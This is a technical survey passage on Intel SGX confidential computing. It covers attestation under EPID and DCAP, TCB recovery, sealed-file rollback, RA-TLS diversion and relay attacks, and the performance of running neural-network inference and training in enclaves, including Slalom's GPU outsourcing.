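Intel's original attestation scheme used Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a group signature scheme. An EPID signature proves that it came from a genuine processor in a large group without revealing which one. This suited home computers, whose owners might not want every website to recognise their chip. But verifiers had to send quotes to Intel's attestation service, which checked them and returned a signed answer, so verification stopped whenever the service was unavailable.

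Intel closed the service on 2 April 2025. It said that many products that used EPID had passed the end of their servicing lifetime and that newer ones support only DCAP. A processor that supports only EPID can still run enclaves, but it can no longer prove this to a remote user through Intel's service.

Under DCAP, the cloud company can download and store the certificates in advance. The hospital can then verify quotes on its own computers using Intel-signed data, without Intel seeing each quote. The hospital can also pay a service to check quotes, such as Intel's Tiber Trust Authority, but then it has to trust the service's answers. DCAP gives up EPID's anonymity because each certificate belongs to a particular machine. The loss matters little in a data centre and can even help, since a verifier could accept quotes only from known servers.

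### When a flaw makes a server out of date

Intel often fixes flaws in SGX by issuing new microcode or firmware. An unpatched server still has a genuine processor and can produce correctly signed quotes. Intel uses a process it calls TCB recovery to let verifiers distinguish unpatched servers from patched ones.

Each patch raises a security version number. The processor uses these numbers when it derives the key that certifies the quoting enclave, so old microcode cannot derive the new version's key. Intel issues certificates for the new keys and publishes a signed list with a status for each combination of version numbers. The verifier looks up the server's numbers in the list and gets a result such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate".

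Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists what operators must do for each flaw and processor. On third-generation Xeon servers, the operating system can load the new microcode for Indirect Target Selection, a 2025 flaw, without a reboot. The operator must then shut down every enclave, run the EUPDATESVN instruction and restart them. Fixing other flaws requires new start-up firmware from the server's manufacturer and a reboot.

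On the day Intel discloses a flaw, it releases the new verification data only to verifiers that request "early" updates. Verifiers that request "standard" updates, or don't specify, receive it 12 months later. For the recovery that covered Indirect Target Selection, the two dates were 13 May 2025 and 13 May 2026. A hospital that kept the default setting could therefore have accepted an unpatched server as up to date for a year after the flaw became public. The delay gives operators, some of whom patch slowly, time to install patches before their customers' checks begin to fail.

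Intel lets the verifier decide whether to trust an out-of-date server, noting that developers differ in how much risk they tolerate. The hospital might refuse the server, allow a few weeks' grace, or accept it if the flaw does not affect the classifier. The vendor has reason to be stricter, because an attacker who exploits the flaw once can keep a copy of the weights permanently, while the hospital exposes only the X-rays it sends before the server is patched.

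### Sealed files and rollback

An enclave's memory is lost when the enclave shuts down. To keep data, the enclave can seal it, which means encrypting it with a key that the processor derives from one of the enclave's identities and a secret in the chip. The host then stores the encrypted file.

If the enclave derives a file's encryption key from MRENCLAVE, only identical code on the same processor can open the file, so even a one-line update loses access. If it derives the key from MRSIGNER, the vendor's later versions can open the file too. The key also depends on security version numbers, so a newer version can obtain the keys of older ones, but an old version with a known bug cannot obtain its replacement's key.

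Sealing does not show whether a file is the latest one. Suppose the vendor's enclave keeps its count of each customer's queries in a sealed file. The host can save a copy while the count is low and, when the customer nears the limit of 1,000, restart the enclave with the old copy. Because the copy is genuine and the processor derives the right key, the file opens normally and the customer can use most of the limit again. The host can repeat this indefinitely. The version numbers that protect evicted pages don't help, because they disappear when the enclave shuts down.

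To detect the old file, the enclave needs a counter that only goes up and that the host cannot reset. It raises the counter each time it seals the count and stores the counter's value in the file. When it restarts, it rejects any file whose value differs from the counter's. The SGX instructions do not provide a counter that survives a restart, so the enclave must use one elsewhere, such as on the vendor's own server. A crash between raising the counter and saving the file makes the enclave reject its latest valid file, so the design needs a safe way to recover.

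An outside counter can also stop the host from starting two copies of the enclave from one file and giving each its own 1,000 queries. Both copies must report their queries to the same counter, which adds a network message for each query or batch of queries.

The host can also roll back the model. If the vendor withdraws a faulty classifier whose enclave has sealed the key to its weights, the host can keep running the old version. The vendor can avoid this by having the enclave request the key at every start instead of sealing it. The key broker for virtual machine disks works this way, but it releases the same password at each start, so an old copy of the disk would still open unless something else checked its age.

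### Diversion: a valid quote from the wrong machine

Many systems combine attestation with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web connections. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, a short exchange of messages in which the two sides agree on secret keys and the server usually proves its name with a certificate. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), a paper by Intel researchers, describes RA-TLS, a version for SGX in which the server's certificate also carries attestation evidence that covers its TLS public key. The client can check the certificate and the evidence locally, without changes to its TLS library.

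In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) analysed RA-TLS and a proposed internet standard that uses attestation during the handshake, and found that both verify what the server is running but not whose server it is. An attacker who controls the network can therefore divert the hospital's connection to any machine that runs the same software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area such as an enclave.

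If an attacker diverts the hospital's connection to a sound machine, the X-rays still reach a genuine classifier enclave, but they are at risk if the attacker has broken that machine. *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) defines a diversion attack as one in which the attacker also has the attestation key of any machine, wherever it is. The attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to sign a quote for the vendor's classifier. The hospital would accept the quote and send its X-rays to the attacker. An ordinary web certificate would have exposed the substitution, unless the attacker had also stolen the vendor's certificate key.

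This finding applies directly to SGX because the users of RA-TLS include the SGX software development kit and Gramine, a library operating system that lets ordinary programs run inside an enclave without being rewritten (Sardar, 2024). According to slides from the software conference FOSDEM (2026), attestation prepared before the handshake also lets an attacker replay old evidence in a certificate.

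*Separate but Together* (Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the certificate and the attestation as independent assurances, so that an attacker has to defeat both. *TEE Anchor* (2026) instead has an organisation vouch that a machine belongs to it. The paper argues that diverting a connection is a threat only if the connection ends at a machine open to physical attack, so ruling out such machines is enough. This holds only if attackers cannot obtain the keys through software attacks.

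### Relay: a valid quote from the wrong connection

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) studied a different attack. They assumed the diversion problem was solved and asked whether a quote sent during the handshake belongs to the same connection as the data that follows. They compared seven values a server might put into the quote to tie it to the connection. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) later updated the list of products that used each value.

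| Value in the quote | Used by |
|---|---|
| 1. Random number from the client's first TLS message | Meta's AI system, as of July 2026 |
| 2. Separate random number for attestation | No product listed |
| 3. Early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | No product listed |
| 4. Server's public key | No product listed |
| 5. Values 2 and 3 | No product listed |
| 6. Values 2 and 4 | Contrast by Edgeless Systems; Cocos AI 0.8.2; a reference implementation from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group; Meta's revised specification |
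| 7. Values 2, 3 and 4 | An early draft of the proposed standard |

The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol by an adversary who controls the network but cannot break the encryption itself. They tested this property for every quote q and all connection secrets x and y:

(client accepts q with secret x) and (server issues q with secret y) ⇒ x = y

If the property holds, an attacker cannot reuse a quote from one connection in another. The researchers tested the property for three secrets: the first secret the two sides agree on, the key that encrypts the rest of the handshake, and the key that encrypts the application's data. The third matters most to the hospital because it protects the X-rays, but none of the seven values was enough to secure it.

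An attacker can easily defeat a check that relies on the random number alone. The attacker opens a connection with the hospital, passes the hospital's random number to the real classifier and returns the classifier's quote. The quote is genuine and contains the right number, but the hospital is connected to the attacker instead of the classifier.

A quote that contains the server's public key is harder to misuse, because the attacker must also have the matching private key. The researchers consider this a realistic risk, since a faulty random number generator, a bug or an outsider who supplied the key could expose it. The public entry for the flaw, *CVE-2026-33697*, covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel confidential virtual machines. According to a summary by the security company OffSeq, also titled *CVE-2026-33697*, an attacker would need physical access or an advanced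 side-channel attack to get the key. Sardar and colleagues maintain that early attestation can fail without physical access. Both accept that the key has to leak, but they disagree about how likely that is. The exchange in the hospital example also depends on the private key staying secret, because it relies on a nonce and a public key.

The researchers recommend performing attestation after the handshake and tying the quote to the completed connection's secret. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the hospital and the classifier, each with a different secret, so a quote made for one connection fails on the other even if the server's private key has leaked.

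### How vendors responded

Cocos AI acknowledged the flaw. In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina and Miladinovic described its first repair, which tied the quote to the key that encrypts the handshake. In August 2026 the company published two further critical advisories. In one, it reported that its software could accept AMD evidence with an empty field for binding data, so nothing tied the evidence to the connection. Cocos AI then switched to performing attestation after the handshake.

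Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) report in *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* that by 26 November 2026, the developers of all but two major implementations had archived them or moved to attestation after the handshake, and that the editors of the original standards draft had withdrawn it. The researchers still consider the two exceptions, Contrast and Meta's system, vulnerable, though neither is an SGX product. The title of OffSeq's vulnerability listing, *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), implies that Edgeless Systems fixed the problem in version 1.16.0, which conflicts with the researchers' assessment.

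*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a reply from the confidential-computing company Anjuna, accepts the research but objects to headlines calling the whole technology broken. It argues that the flaw is in one way of building the protocol, not in the hardware or remote attestation. The formal results support this for relay attacks, since a different protocol stops them on the same processors. Diversion is harder to separate from the hardware because it becomes dangerous when someone extracts a key from a chip.

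Other researchers have proposed partial defenses. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) treats relay and diversion as two ways to make the client send its secret to a receiver that the attacker can read. The attacker needs either a live environment that the client accepts or a copy of the genuine receiver's secret state. *PRA-TLS* (2026) uses a key that two TEEs can both derive only if they are on the same machine. One TEE encrypts the verifier's nonce and the other must decrypt it, so a request relayed to a different machine fails. An attacker who has broken into the intended machine's TEE could still obtain the key and pass the test.

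## Measurements of whole models running inside enclaves

The hospital can use remote attestation to check what code is running in an enclave, but the vendor first has to get a classifier to run there. Frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which supply the numerical routines for training and running models, rely on the operating system to open files, start threads and handle network connections. Programs request these services through system calls, which SGX does not allow from inside an enclave. Developers can add a layer that supplies the missing services to an existing framework, or write a small inference engine that needs few of them.

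### Running an existing framework

The layer that handles the framework's system calls is usually a library operating system. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) used Gramine, which is open source. The vendor starts with a manifest, a configuration file that sets the enclave's size and number of threads, names the program to run and the files it may trust, and specifies where to get decryption keys. Gramine intercepts the framework's system calls and completes some of them inside the enclave. For the rest, the thread leaves the enclave, the host carries out the request, and the thread returns with the result. Gramine can also encrypt files before they reach the host's disk and check them when the program reads them back.

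Intel describes a design of this kind for TensorFlow Serving, a program that answers requests using a trained model, and reports that the design needed no source code changes. The vendor releases the model's key after attestation, as in the hospital example. Gramine decrypts the model file when TensorFlow Serving starts, and rejects the file if someone has altered it.

SCONE achieves much the same by replacing the standard C library, through which most programs make their system calls. Threads inside the enclave pass their requests to threads outside it, which make the calls. While a thread waits for a reply, a scheduler inside the enclave switches to other work. This avoids many exits from the enclave. SCONE also encrypts what the program writes to disk or sends over the network, and checks the host's replies for errors such as manipulated pointers. Occlum, another library operating system,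 packs the program, its libraries and its settings into a single file system image.

Running "unmodified" software in an enclave can still take a good deal of work. In *TensorSCONE*, Kunkel, Quoc and colleagues (2019) used SCONE to run TensorFlow in an enclave. They had to remove a linker option and disable a debugging feature before TensorFlow would compile with SCONE's library. They also rewrote their training program in C++ because SCONE did not yet fully support a system call that TensorFlow's Python package needed. Chrapek and colleagues found that a call Gramine only partly implements can slow a program considerably.

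Python causes another problem because it loads libraries while it runs, so the enclave's measurement doesn't cover them. SCONE disables such loading by default. *secureTF* (Quoc, Gregor and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the same system, enables it and has SCONE authenticate each library as it loads. The hospital's auditors would then have to examine the list of approved libraries as well as the measured code.

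### How much code the enclave contains

A library operating system protects a framework from the host but adds the whole framework to the trusted computing base. Most published sizes are in megabytes, which only roughly indicate how much code an auditor would have to read.

| Software | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow 2.13.1 | 1.3 GB | InferONNX |
| PyTorch | About 760 MB | InferONNX |
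| TensorFlow program built for SCONE | 87.4 MB | secureTF |
| Occlum image with the InferONNX server and its libraries | 59 MB | InferONNX |
| Tract, an inference engine written in Rust | 46 MB | InferONNX |
| TensorFlow Lite program built for SCONE | 1.9 MB | secureTF |

TensorFlow Lite, a reduced version of TensorFlow for phones, can run models but not train them. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis (2025) built InferONNX, an inference service, around Tract and ran it on Occlum.

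Li, Li and Gao (2023), in *Secure MLaaS with Temper*, left out the machine-learning framework. They used TVM, a compiler that turns a trained model into machine code, and wrote a 410-line Rust program to handle attestation and user requests. The 410 lines exclude the compiled model and the Rust runtime, which are also inside the enclaves and must be correct too.

Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis object to compiled models when the model's owner and its users distrust each other. For example, a vendor could hide code in a compiled model to leak a hospital's X-rays. Their system, InferONNX, instead runs a general interpreter for ONNX, a standard format that describes a model as a graph of known operations. The hospital can audit the interpreter once and then accept new models without checking each one's machine code. The interpreter takes up enclave memory, which was very scarce on the client processors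 that Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis used.

### Where the time goes

Enclave transitions, the most obvious source of delay, matter less for a classifier than for a program that constantly reads files. When Kunkel and colleagues traced TensorFlow Lite as it classified 1,000 images, system calls took under five seconds of a run of about seven and a half minutes. Nearly all of the system-call time went on a lock that threads use to wait for each other, and SCONE can handle that lock inside the enclave.

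Memory encryption slowed programs by only a few per cent on average in Gueron's tests of client SGX, but paging slows a model far more once it outgrows the enclave page cache (EPC). VGG-16, an image classifier widely used in these experiments, has about 138 million weights, which take up 552 MB at four bytes each. Client SGX leaves only about 93 MB for an enclave's code and data. The classifier uses its weights in the same order for every image, so if the operating system evicts the page that has gone unused the longest, it evicts each page of weights before the classifier needs it again.

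The weights fill about 135,000 pages. *Characterizing AI Model Inference Applications Running in the SGX Environment* (Jing, Bao and colleagues, 2021) cites measurements by the developers of SCONE showing that accessing a page in the EPC takes about 200 processor cycles and accessing an evicted page takes about 40,000. Reloading all the weights for each image would therefore take roughly 5.4 billion cycles, a delay of 1.5 seconds at 3.6 GHz.

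The calculation also needs working memory. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across an image, and many frameworks speed this up by copying every patch under the filter into one large matrix. With a filter of 3 × 3, each value appears in up to nine patches. In VGG-16's second layer, the input has 224 × 224 positions and 64 channels, so the matrix takes

224 × 224 × 64 × 9 × 4 bytes = 115.6 MB,

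which exceeds the whole EPC before the program loads any weights.

Jing and colleagues took a more favourable view of paging, concluding that the existing policy works well for the three neural networks and the set of decision trees they tested. They recorded the models' memory accesses in SGX's simulation mode, which runs the software without the hardware protection, and replayed them through a simulated EPC of 96 MB. They then counted how many other pages each program used before returning to a given page. In the neural networks, over 40% of returns came after at most one other page, and in the decision trees around 90% did. Very few returns came after more than 25,000 pages, the number the EPC can hold.

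But even rare misses can take up much of the running time. If a fraction p of accesses are to evicted pages, the average access takes 200 + 39,800p cycles, so one miss in 200 accesses roughly doubles the average time. Jing and colleagues also left out the loading stage and did not measure running times, so their traces do not conflict with the large slowdowns others found on real hardware.

Starting an enclave is slow too. Li and colleagues measured 462 milliseconds of server time for a standard attestation, whereas their system ran MobileNetV1, a small image classifier, in 24 milliseconds. For ResNet-152, a much larger model, copying the weights into the enclave took longer than classifying the image. When a service built a new enclave for every user, models ran 5 to 25 times slower than they did without SGX. Start-up caused most of the delay for small models, and paging added to it for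 large ones. Contacting Intel's former attestation service also added delay. Quoc and colleagues replaced it with a service on their own cluster, which cut the time for attestation and key transfer from about 325 milliseconds to 17.

### Ways to avoid paging and loading

The simplest way to speed up a model in an enclave is to use a smaller framework. Quoc and colleagues ran Inception-v3, a 91 MB image classifier, in an enclave with full TensorFlow and with TensorFlow Lite. The full version took 49.8 seconds per image, and Lite took 0.7 seconds. They attribute the gap to memory, because the full version's program nearly fills the EPC by itself. The two versions also calculate differently, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

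Lee, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Occlumency*, kept the weights in ordinary memory, outside the enclave, and copied in each layer's weights just before using them. This avoids the encryption and decryption that paging requires. They also discarded each layer's output as soon as no later layer needed it, and split the large matrices used for convolution. If I is the matrix of image patches and K the matrix of filters, the product can be computed in n parts,

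I · K = I₁K₁ + I₂K₂ + … + IₙKₙ,

where each Iᵢ is a block of columns of I and each Kᵢ the matching rows of K. Only one block of patches has to be in memory at a time. Occlumency doubles the number of parts until a block takes less than 32 MB, so the 115.6 MB matrix needs four parts of 28.9 MB.

Because the weights are stored outside the enclave, the host could change them, so the enclave compares a hash of each layer's weights with a stored value. If the enclave hashed the weights in place and then read them again to use them, an attacker could alter them between the two reads. Occlumency therefore copies the weights into the enclave and hashes the copy, which made it 27% slower than checking them in place. It uses xxHash, which is fast but not designed to resist deliberate forgery, so an attacker might be able to construct altered weights with the right hash. A cryptographic hash would be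 safer but slower.

Occlumency protects a hospital's data better than a vendor's model. The X-rays, diagnoses and all intermediate results stay in the enclave, but the host can read every model weight. Lee and colleagues accepted this because many developers use public models.

InferONNX protects the weights as well. It divides a model into consecutive groups of operations, each small enough to fit in the EPC, and stores them encrypted on disk. The enclave loads a group, decrypts it, runs it and passes the output to the next group. The Occlum image leaves about 41 MB of client SGX's memory free, so even SqueezeNet, a 4.8 MB model, needed three groups. EfficientNet V2, at 451 MB, needed 77.

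Temper, the system that Li and colleagues built, spreads the groups over several machines. Each enclave keeps its own weights permanently, and only intermediate results travel between machines, at a cost of about 17 milliseconds per megabyte including encryption. More machines mean less paging but more network traffic. If group i takes cᵢ to compute and mᵢ to send, Temper can minimise the delay for one user,

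Σ (cᵢ + mᵢ),

or maximise the number of images per server by minimising

n × max(cᵢ, mᵢ),

since a pipeline of n machines can deliver results only as fast as its slowest step.

Temper also reuses its enclaves for different customers to avoid restarting and reloading them. One enclave attests to each new user on behalf of the others, which cut the server's attestation work from 462 milliseconds to 30. The hospital's X-rays therefore pass through the same enclaves as other customers' images, and customers' data stays separate only if Temper erases its memory correctly. Li and colleagues also assume that the model's owner controls the servers and so does not need to hide the weights from the host. The vendor in the hospital example could not assume this because it rents its server.

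### Client SGX results

The following measurements all come from client SGX, with 90 to 100 MB of usable memory. A slowdown of 2 means the model took twice as long as the baseline.

| Experiment | Hardware | Models | Baseline | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorSCONE, Kunkel and colleagues | Xeon E3-1280 v6 | Inception-v4 (163 MB) | TensorFlow Lite without SGX | 3.2 |
| secureTF, Quoc and colleagues | Core i7-6700, one thread | DenseNet, Inception-v3 and Inception-v4 (42 to 163 MB) | The same software in simulation mode | 1.12 to 1.39 |
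| Caffe in an enclave, Lee and colleagues | Core i7-7700 | Eight, including VGG-16 and ResNet-152 | Caffe without SGX | 6.4 |
| Occlumency, Lee and colleagues | Core i7-7700 | The same eight | Caffe without SGX | 1.72 on average |
| Temper, Li and colleagues | Four Core i7-9700 machines | Seven, including MobileNetV1 and VGG-19 | TVM on one machine without SGX | 2.1 on average |
| InferONNX, whole models in memory, Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis | Core i7-7700 | Eight (4.8 to 451 MB) | The same engine without SGX | Up to 3.65 |

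The table can't be used to rank the systems because their baselines differ too much. Kunkel and colleagues compared TensorSCONE with TensorFlow Lite built on the usual C library. Switching to the library that SCONE modifies reduced speed by 22% even without SGX. Temper's figure compares several machines with one, so its protection requires additional hardware as well as adding delay. Li and colleagues had only four computers, so for models that needed more, they ran the groups of enclaves in turn and added up the times.

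The two SCONE studies also disagree on how much SGX slows Inception-v4 running in TensorFlow Lite. Compared with simulation mode, SGX slowed the model by a factor of 2.7 in TensorSCONE but only 1.12 in secureTF. The secureTF test ran on a single thread, so calculation may have taken up more of the running time and made the relative slowdown from paging smaller. The smallest model in secureTF had the largest relative slowdown, whereas paging alone would slow larger models more.

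InferONNX reports that partitioning made models run 1.5 to 4 times faster than when the whole model was loaded from disk into an enclave. For large models, loading from disk took 3.8 to 6.2 times as long as using a model already in the enclave's memory. Partitioning recovered most of the lost time but did not bring the models close to their speed without SGX.

The protected models also could not run on graphics processors (GPUs), which client SGX could not cover. An unprotected NVIDIA P100 GPU ran ResNet models about 18 times faster than Occlumency, and AlexNet and VGG models about 125 times faster. Slalom and later systems therefore split a model between an enclave and a GPU.

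These timings don't show whether secrets leaked. Kunkel, Quoc, Lee and their colleagues all left side-channel attacks out of scope. Lee and colleagues argue that a neural network's memory accesses depend on its structure and not on the user's image, and Li and colleagues argue the same for typical layers. Testing this would require recording the accesses for different images. If the accesses differ, an oblivious algorithm can hide the difference, but it would add to the slowdowns in the table.

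### Training inside enclaves

Training needs more memory than inference. Inference can discard a layer's output once the next layer has used it, but training must keep these outputs to calculate each weight's gradient, the size and direction of its adjustment. The gradients also need memory. For VGG-16 they take 552 MB, as much as the weights, for a total of 1.1 GB before counting layer outputs or training images.

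Two prototypes from 2018, Chiron and Myelin, were designed for training on private data. Chiron lets data owners train a model on a provider's server without revealing their records. Quoc and colleagues criticise it for running only one thread in each enclave and for filling the scarce memory with an interpreter and a model compiler. Myelin compiles models with TVM, which reduces both memory use and computation time. But when Li and colleagues ran Myelin as an inference system, large models still paged heavily, and Temper's delay was 4.9 times shorter than Myelin's on average.

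Kunkel and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels. SGX made training about four times slower. Inside the enclave, going from one thread to four nearly doubled the training time. In simulation mode the extra threads helped slightly, so this slowdown came from the enclave hardware, not the training program.

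Quoc and colleagues trained on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, using up to three servers. Training was about 14 times slower than with ordinary TensorFlow, and they concluded that deep learning was not feasible in enclaves on that hardware. They then used simulation mode to estimate the effect of a larger EPC. The slowdown fell to 6 times, and to 2.3 times when they also switched off encryption of traffic between servers. A scheduling fault in SCONE, which its developers later fixed, caused part of the remaining slowdown. Simulation mode also removes memory encryption and enclave transitions, so these figures understate the slowdown in a real enclave with enough memory.

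Federated learning puts much less work in the enclave. Each hospital trains on its own patients' records and sends only its updated weights to a central server, which combines them. These updates can still reveal something about the records. Quoc and colleagues describe several hospitals that combined their updates in secureTF enclaves while training a model to diagnose brain tumours. Each hospital checked the enclave by remote attestation before sending anything.

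Even a small EPC should be enough for combining updates. If the server takes a plain average of the hospitals' updates, the enclave can compute it one block of weights at a time, so it never needs a whole model in memory. Quoc and colleagues did not publish timings for this deployment. The enclave also cannot verify that a hospital's update came from genuine records, because it has no control over how each hospital trained.

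### What Scalable SGX changed

Scalable SGX offered up to 512 GB of enclave memory per processor in 2021. Lee and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that the limit might rise to 256 MB but was unlikely to rise much further, because each enclave was supposed to hold only a small trusted function. VGG-16's weights take up about a thousandth of 512 GB, and a language model with 8 billion weights needs 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so both fit easily. Servers therefore no longer have the memory constraint behind the client results, although the techniques are still useful when many models share a machine. *SeSeMI* (2024) describes servers with a maximum EPC of 64 GB, which four such language models would fill, leaving no working memory.

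Chrapek and colleagues measured the remaining overhead by running Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, in Gramine on two fifth-generation Xeon Gold 6530 processors. They set the EPC to its maximum size and used AMX, the processors' built-in unit for multiplying matrices. On a single processor, SGX added 4.80% to 6.15% overhead compared with running the same software directly on the machine. Their latency plots omit extreme values, about 0.64% of samples.

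The figure is close to the 5.5% that Gueron found for a program that fitted in client SGX's memory. The two designs encrypt memory differently, so the match may be partly chance, but it supports the view that paging caused most of the earlier slowdowns.

Some bottlenecks remain even with larger memory. A model that spans two processors has to send data over an encrypted link, and Chrapek and colleagues report that the SGX driver cannot properly place data near the processor that uses it. Loading can also be slow. *Polars inside Intel SGX2 Enclaves* (2026) reports tests of a data-analysis library on newer SGX hardware. In one configuration, queries took 38.1 seconds inside the enclave and 24.7 outside, while loading the tables took 330 seconds inside and 123 outside. As the tables grew, the loading slowdown rose from 2.27 to 4.07 times, most plausibly, according to the paper, because the data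 had outgrown the EPC. The tests ran database queries, not models, but a vendor who sets the EPC too small for a model's weights could expect similar delays at start-up.

Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis still used a client processor in 2025. They explained that the newer version of SGX protects less well against physical attacks and that their service had little need for its flexible memory allocation. Most other recent work has moved to newer hardware. *EnclaveX* (2026) uses SCONE in a confidential virtual machine with a protected GPU. SCONE handles attestation and otherwise does not interfere with the model.

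## Experiments that split a model between an enclave and a GPU

An SGX enclave cannot protect data on an ordinary GPU, because the host controls the GPU and can read and change anything the enclave sends there. Some recent server GPUs have a protected mode, but most GPUs in use do not. Developers still want to use GPUs because they are much faster than enclaves. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) ran MobileNet at 16 images per second in an enclave on a desktop processor and at 900 on an NVIDIA TITAN XP GPU.

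Nearly all of a neural network's computation happens in linear layers, which multiply inputs by weights and add up the products. Non-linear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, come between these layers. In VGG-16, the non-linear steps took only about 1.5% of the computing time on one processor thread. An enclave could therefore keep the non-linear steps and send the linear layers to the GPU, provided it can hide the data it sends and check the results.

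### Slalom: hiding the input

Slalom hides the hospital's X-rays by adding random numbers to them, a technique called blinding. Blinding hides the data perfectly only if every possible sum is equally likely, which requires a finite set of numbers. Slalom therefore multiplies each input and weight by 256, rounds it to an integer, and calculates modulo the prime p = 2²⁴ − 3. The prime is larger than any value that arises in the tested networks, so no result wraps around. The rounding reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

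Suppose a layer multiplies an input x by a matrix of weights W. Before the X-ray arrives, the enclave chooses a random vector r and calculates Wr. It then handles the layer as follows:

1. The enclave sends x + r to the GPU.
2. The GPU returns W(x + r).
3. The enclave subtracts Wr, which leaves W(x + r) − Wr = Wx.
4. The enclave checks the result, applies the non-linear step and starts on the next layer.

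For example, let the modulus be 11, W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], x = (5, 6) and r = (7, 9). The enclave calculates Wr = (25, 57), which is (3, 2) modulo 11. It sends the GPU x + r = (12, 15), which reduces to (1, 4). The GPU multiplies this by W and returns (9, 19), which reduces to (9, 8). The enclave subtracts (3, 2) and gets (6, 6). This matches Wx = (17, 39), which is also (6, 6) modulo 11. A modulus of 11 is too small to recover the true values of 17 and 39, so Slalom uses a much larger prime.

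The host sees (1, 4), but any x could have produced this message, since for each x exactly one r gives (1, 4). The enclave must use each r only once, because if it blinded two X-rays with the same r, the host could subtract one message from the other and get the difference between the images.

### Slalom: checking the answer

An attacker who controls the GPU could change a diagnosis by returning a false result. Slalom checks for false results with a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, because an enclave that repeated the multiplication itself would gain nothing from the GPU.

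Suppose the GPU claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The enclave picks a random vector s and checks whether

Cs = A(Bs).

This takes three matrix-vector multiplications, or 3n² multiplications of numbers, while calculating AB the usual way takes n³. For n = 1,000, that is 3 million instead of 1 billion.

A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, the difference D = C − AB has a non-zero entry d in some row i and column j. C passes only if Ds = 0, which requires row i of D multiplied by s to be zero. Because d is not zero, only one value of sⱼ satisfies this for any choice of the other entries of s. If the enclave picks each entry uniformly at random from a set S, a wrong result therefore passes with probability at most 1/|S|. Repeating the test k times with new random vectors reduces this to 1/|S|ᵏ.

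The weights stay the same from one X-ray to the next, so Slalom can do part of the test in advance. It calculates t = Wᵀs once, and then checks each claimed result y with

s · y = t · x.

The check needs one multiplication for each input and one for each output. For a layer with 4,096 of each, it takes 8,192 multiplications, compared with about 16.8 million for the layer itself.

In the example above, suppose the enclave chose s = (2, 5), so that t = (6, 2) modulo 11. For the correct result (6, 6), both sides equal 9. If the GPU returns (9, 9) instead of (9, 8), the enclave gets y = (6, 7), the left side becomes 3, and the check fails.

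The enclave can reuse s for many checks because the GPU never sees it. An attacker who knew s could choose an error that the test would miss. Slalom runs the test twice per layer with entries drawn from about 2²⁰ values, so the probability of missing an error in a layer is about 2⁻⁴⁰. For a network with 50 layers, Tramèr and Boneh put the attacker's chance of getting a wrong result accepted at less than 1 in 22 billion.

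### Slalom's speed and its limits

Tramèr and Boneh compared Slalom with running the whole model in the enclave on one thread of a Core i7-6700 processor. The table gives the increase in throughput (images processed per second).

| Model | Results checked | Inputs hidden | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20.3 times | 13.0 times | 10.7 times |
| MobileNet, with some non-linear steps removed | 6.4 times | 5.0 times | 4.1 times |
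| ResNet, five sizes | 6.6 to 14.4 times | Not reported | 4.4 to 9.0 times |

The last ResNet figures come from a preliminary version that did all the necessary operations but did not use properly constructed values to remove the blinding. Checked outsourcing sped up standard MobileNet by a factor of only 3.6. MobileNet does far less work per layer than VGG-16, so checking a result instead of calculating it saves less.

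Slalom also avoids paging, since the values for checking VGG-16 take up only 36 MB. This does not explain the whole speedup, because checked outsourcing still made VGG-16 up to 19.5 times faster when Tramèr and Boneh repeated the experiment on the same processor without SGX. The GPU accounted for at most a tenth of Slalom's running time, so a faster GPU would help little. A modern server with Scalable SGX would run the whole model faster than their single thread did, which would reduce Slalom's advantage.

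The throughput figures exclude the time the enclave spends calculating Wr in advance. This calculation takes as much work as the layer itself, and the enclave has to repeat it with a new r for every layer of every image. Slalom therefore suits a hospital that sends X-rays in bursts, with quiet periods in which the enclave can prepare. VGG-16's linear layers produce 13.6 million outputs per image, so at four bytes each, the enclave also has to store about 54 MB of encrypted prepared values for every X-ray it expects.

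Slalom protects the hospital's X-rays and the correctness of the diagnosis, but it does not hide the weights, because the GPU needs them to do the multiplication. An attacker on the rented server could therefore copy the vendor's model. Slalom also does not work for training, because the weights change after every batch of images and values of Wr prepared in advance would be out of date.

### Keeping only the private layers inside

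Other researchers try to protect the weights, mostly in cases where a vendor installs a model on a customer's computer or phone and the customer might try to copy it. The vendor in the hospital example faces the same problem on a rented server, because the attacker there can also see everything outside the enclave.

*eNNclave* (Schlögl and Böhme, 2020) builds on the common practice of adapting a public model to a new task. The early layers of an image classifier detect general features such as edges and textures, so developers can often reuse them unchanged. eNNclave keeps these layers as published and trains only the last few layers on private data. The early layers therefore contain nothing secret and can run outside the enclave.

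Schlögl and Böhme put the last five layers of VGG-16 in an SGX enclave. Classifying one image took 1.3 seconds, 17 times as long as without protection. Starting the enclave took more than half of that time, so the slowdown would be smaller for many images in a row. They ran the other layers, which were public, on the CPU because their GPU was no faster for single images.

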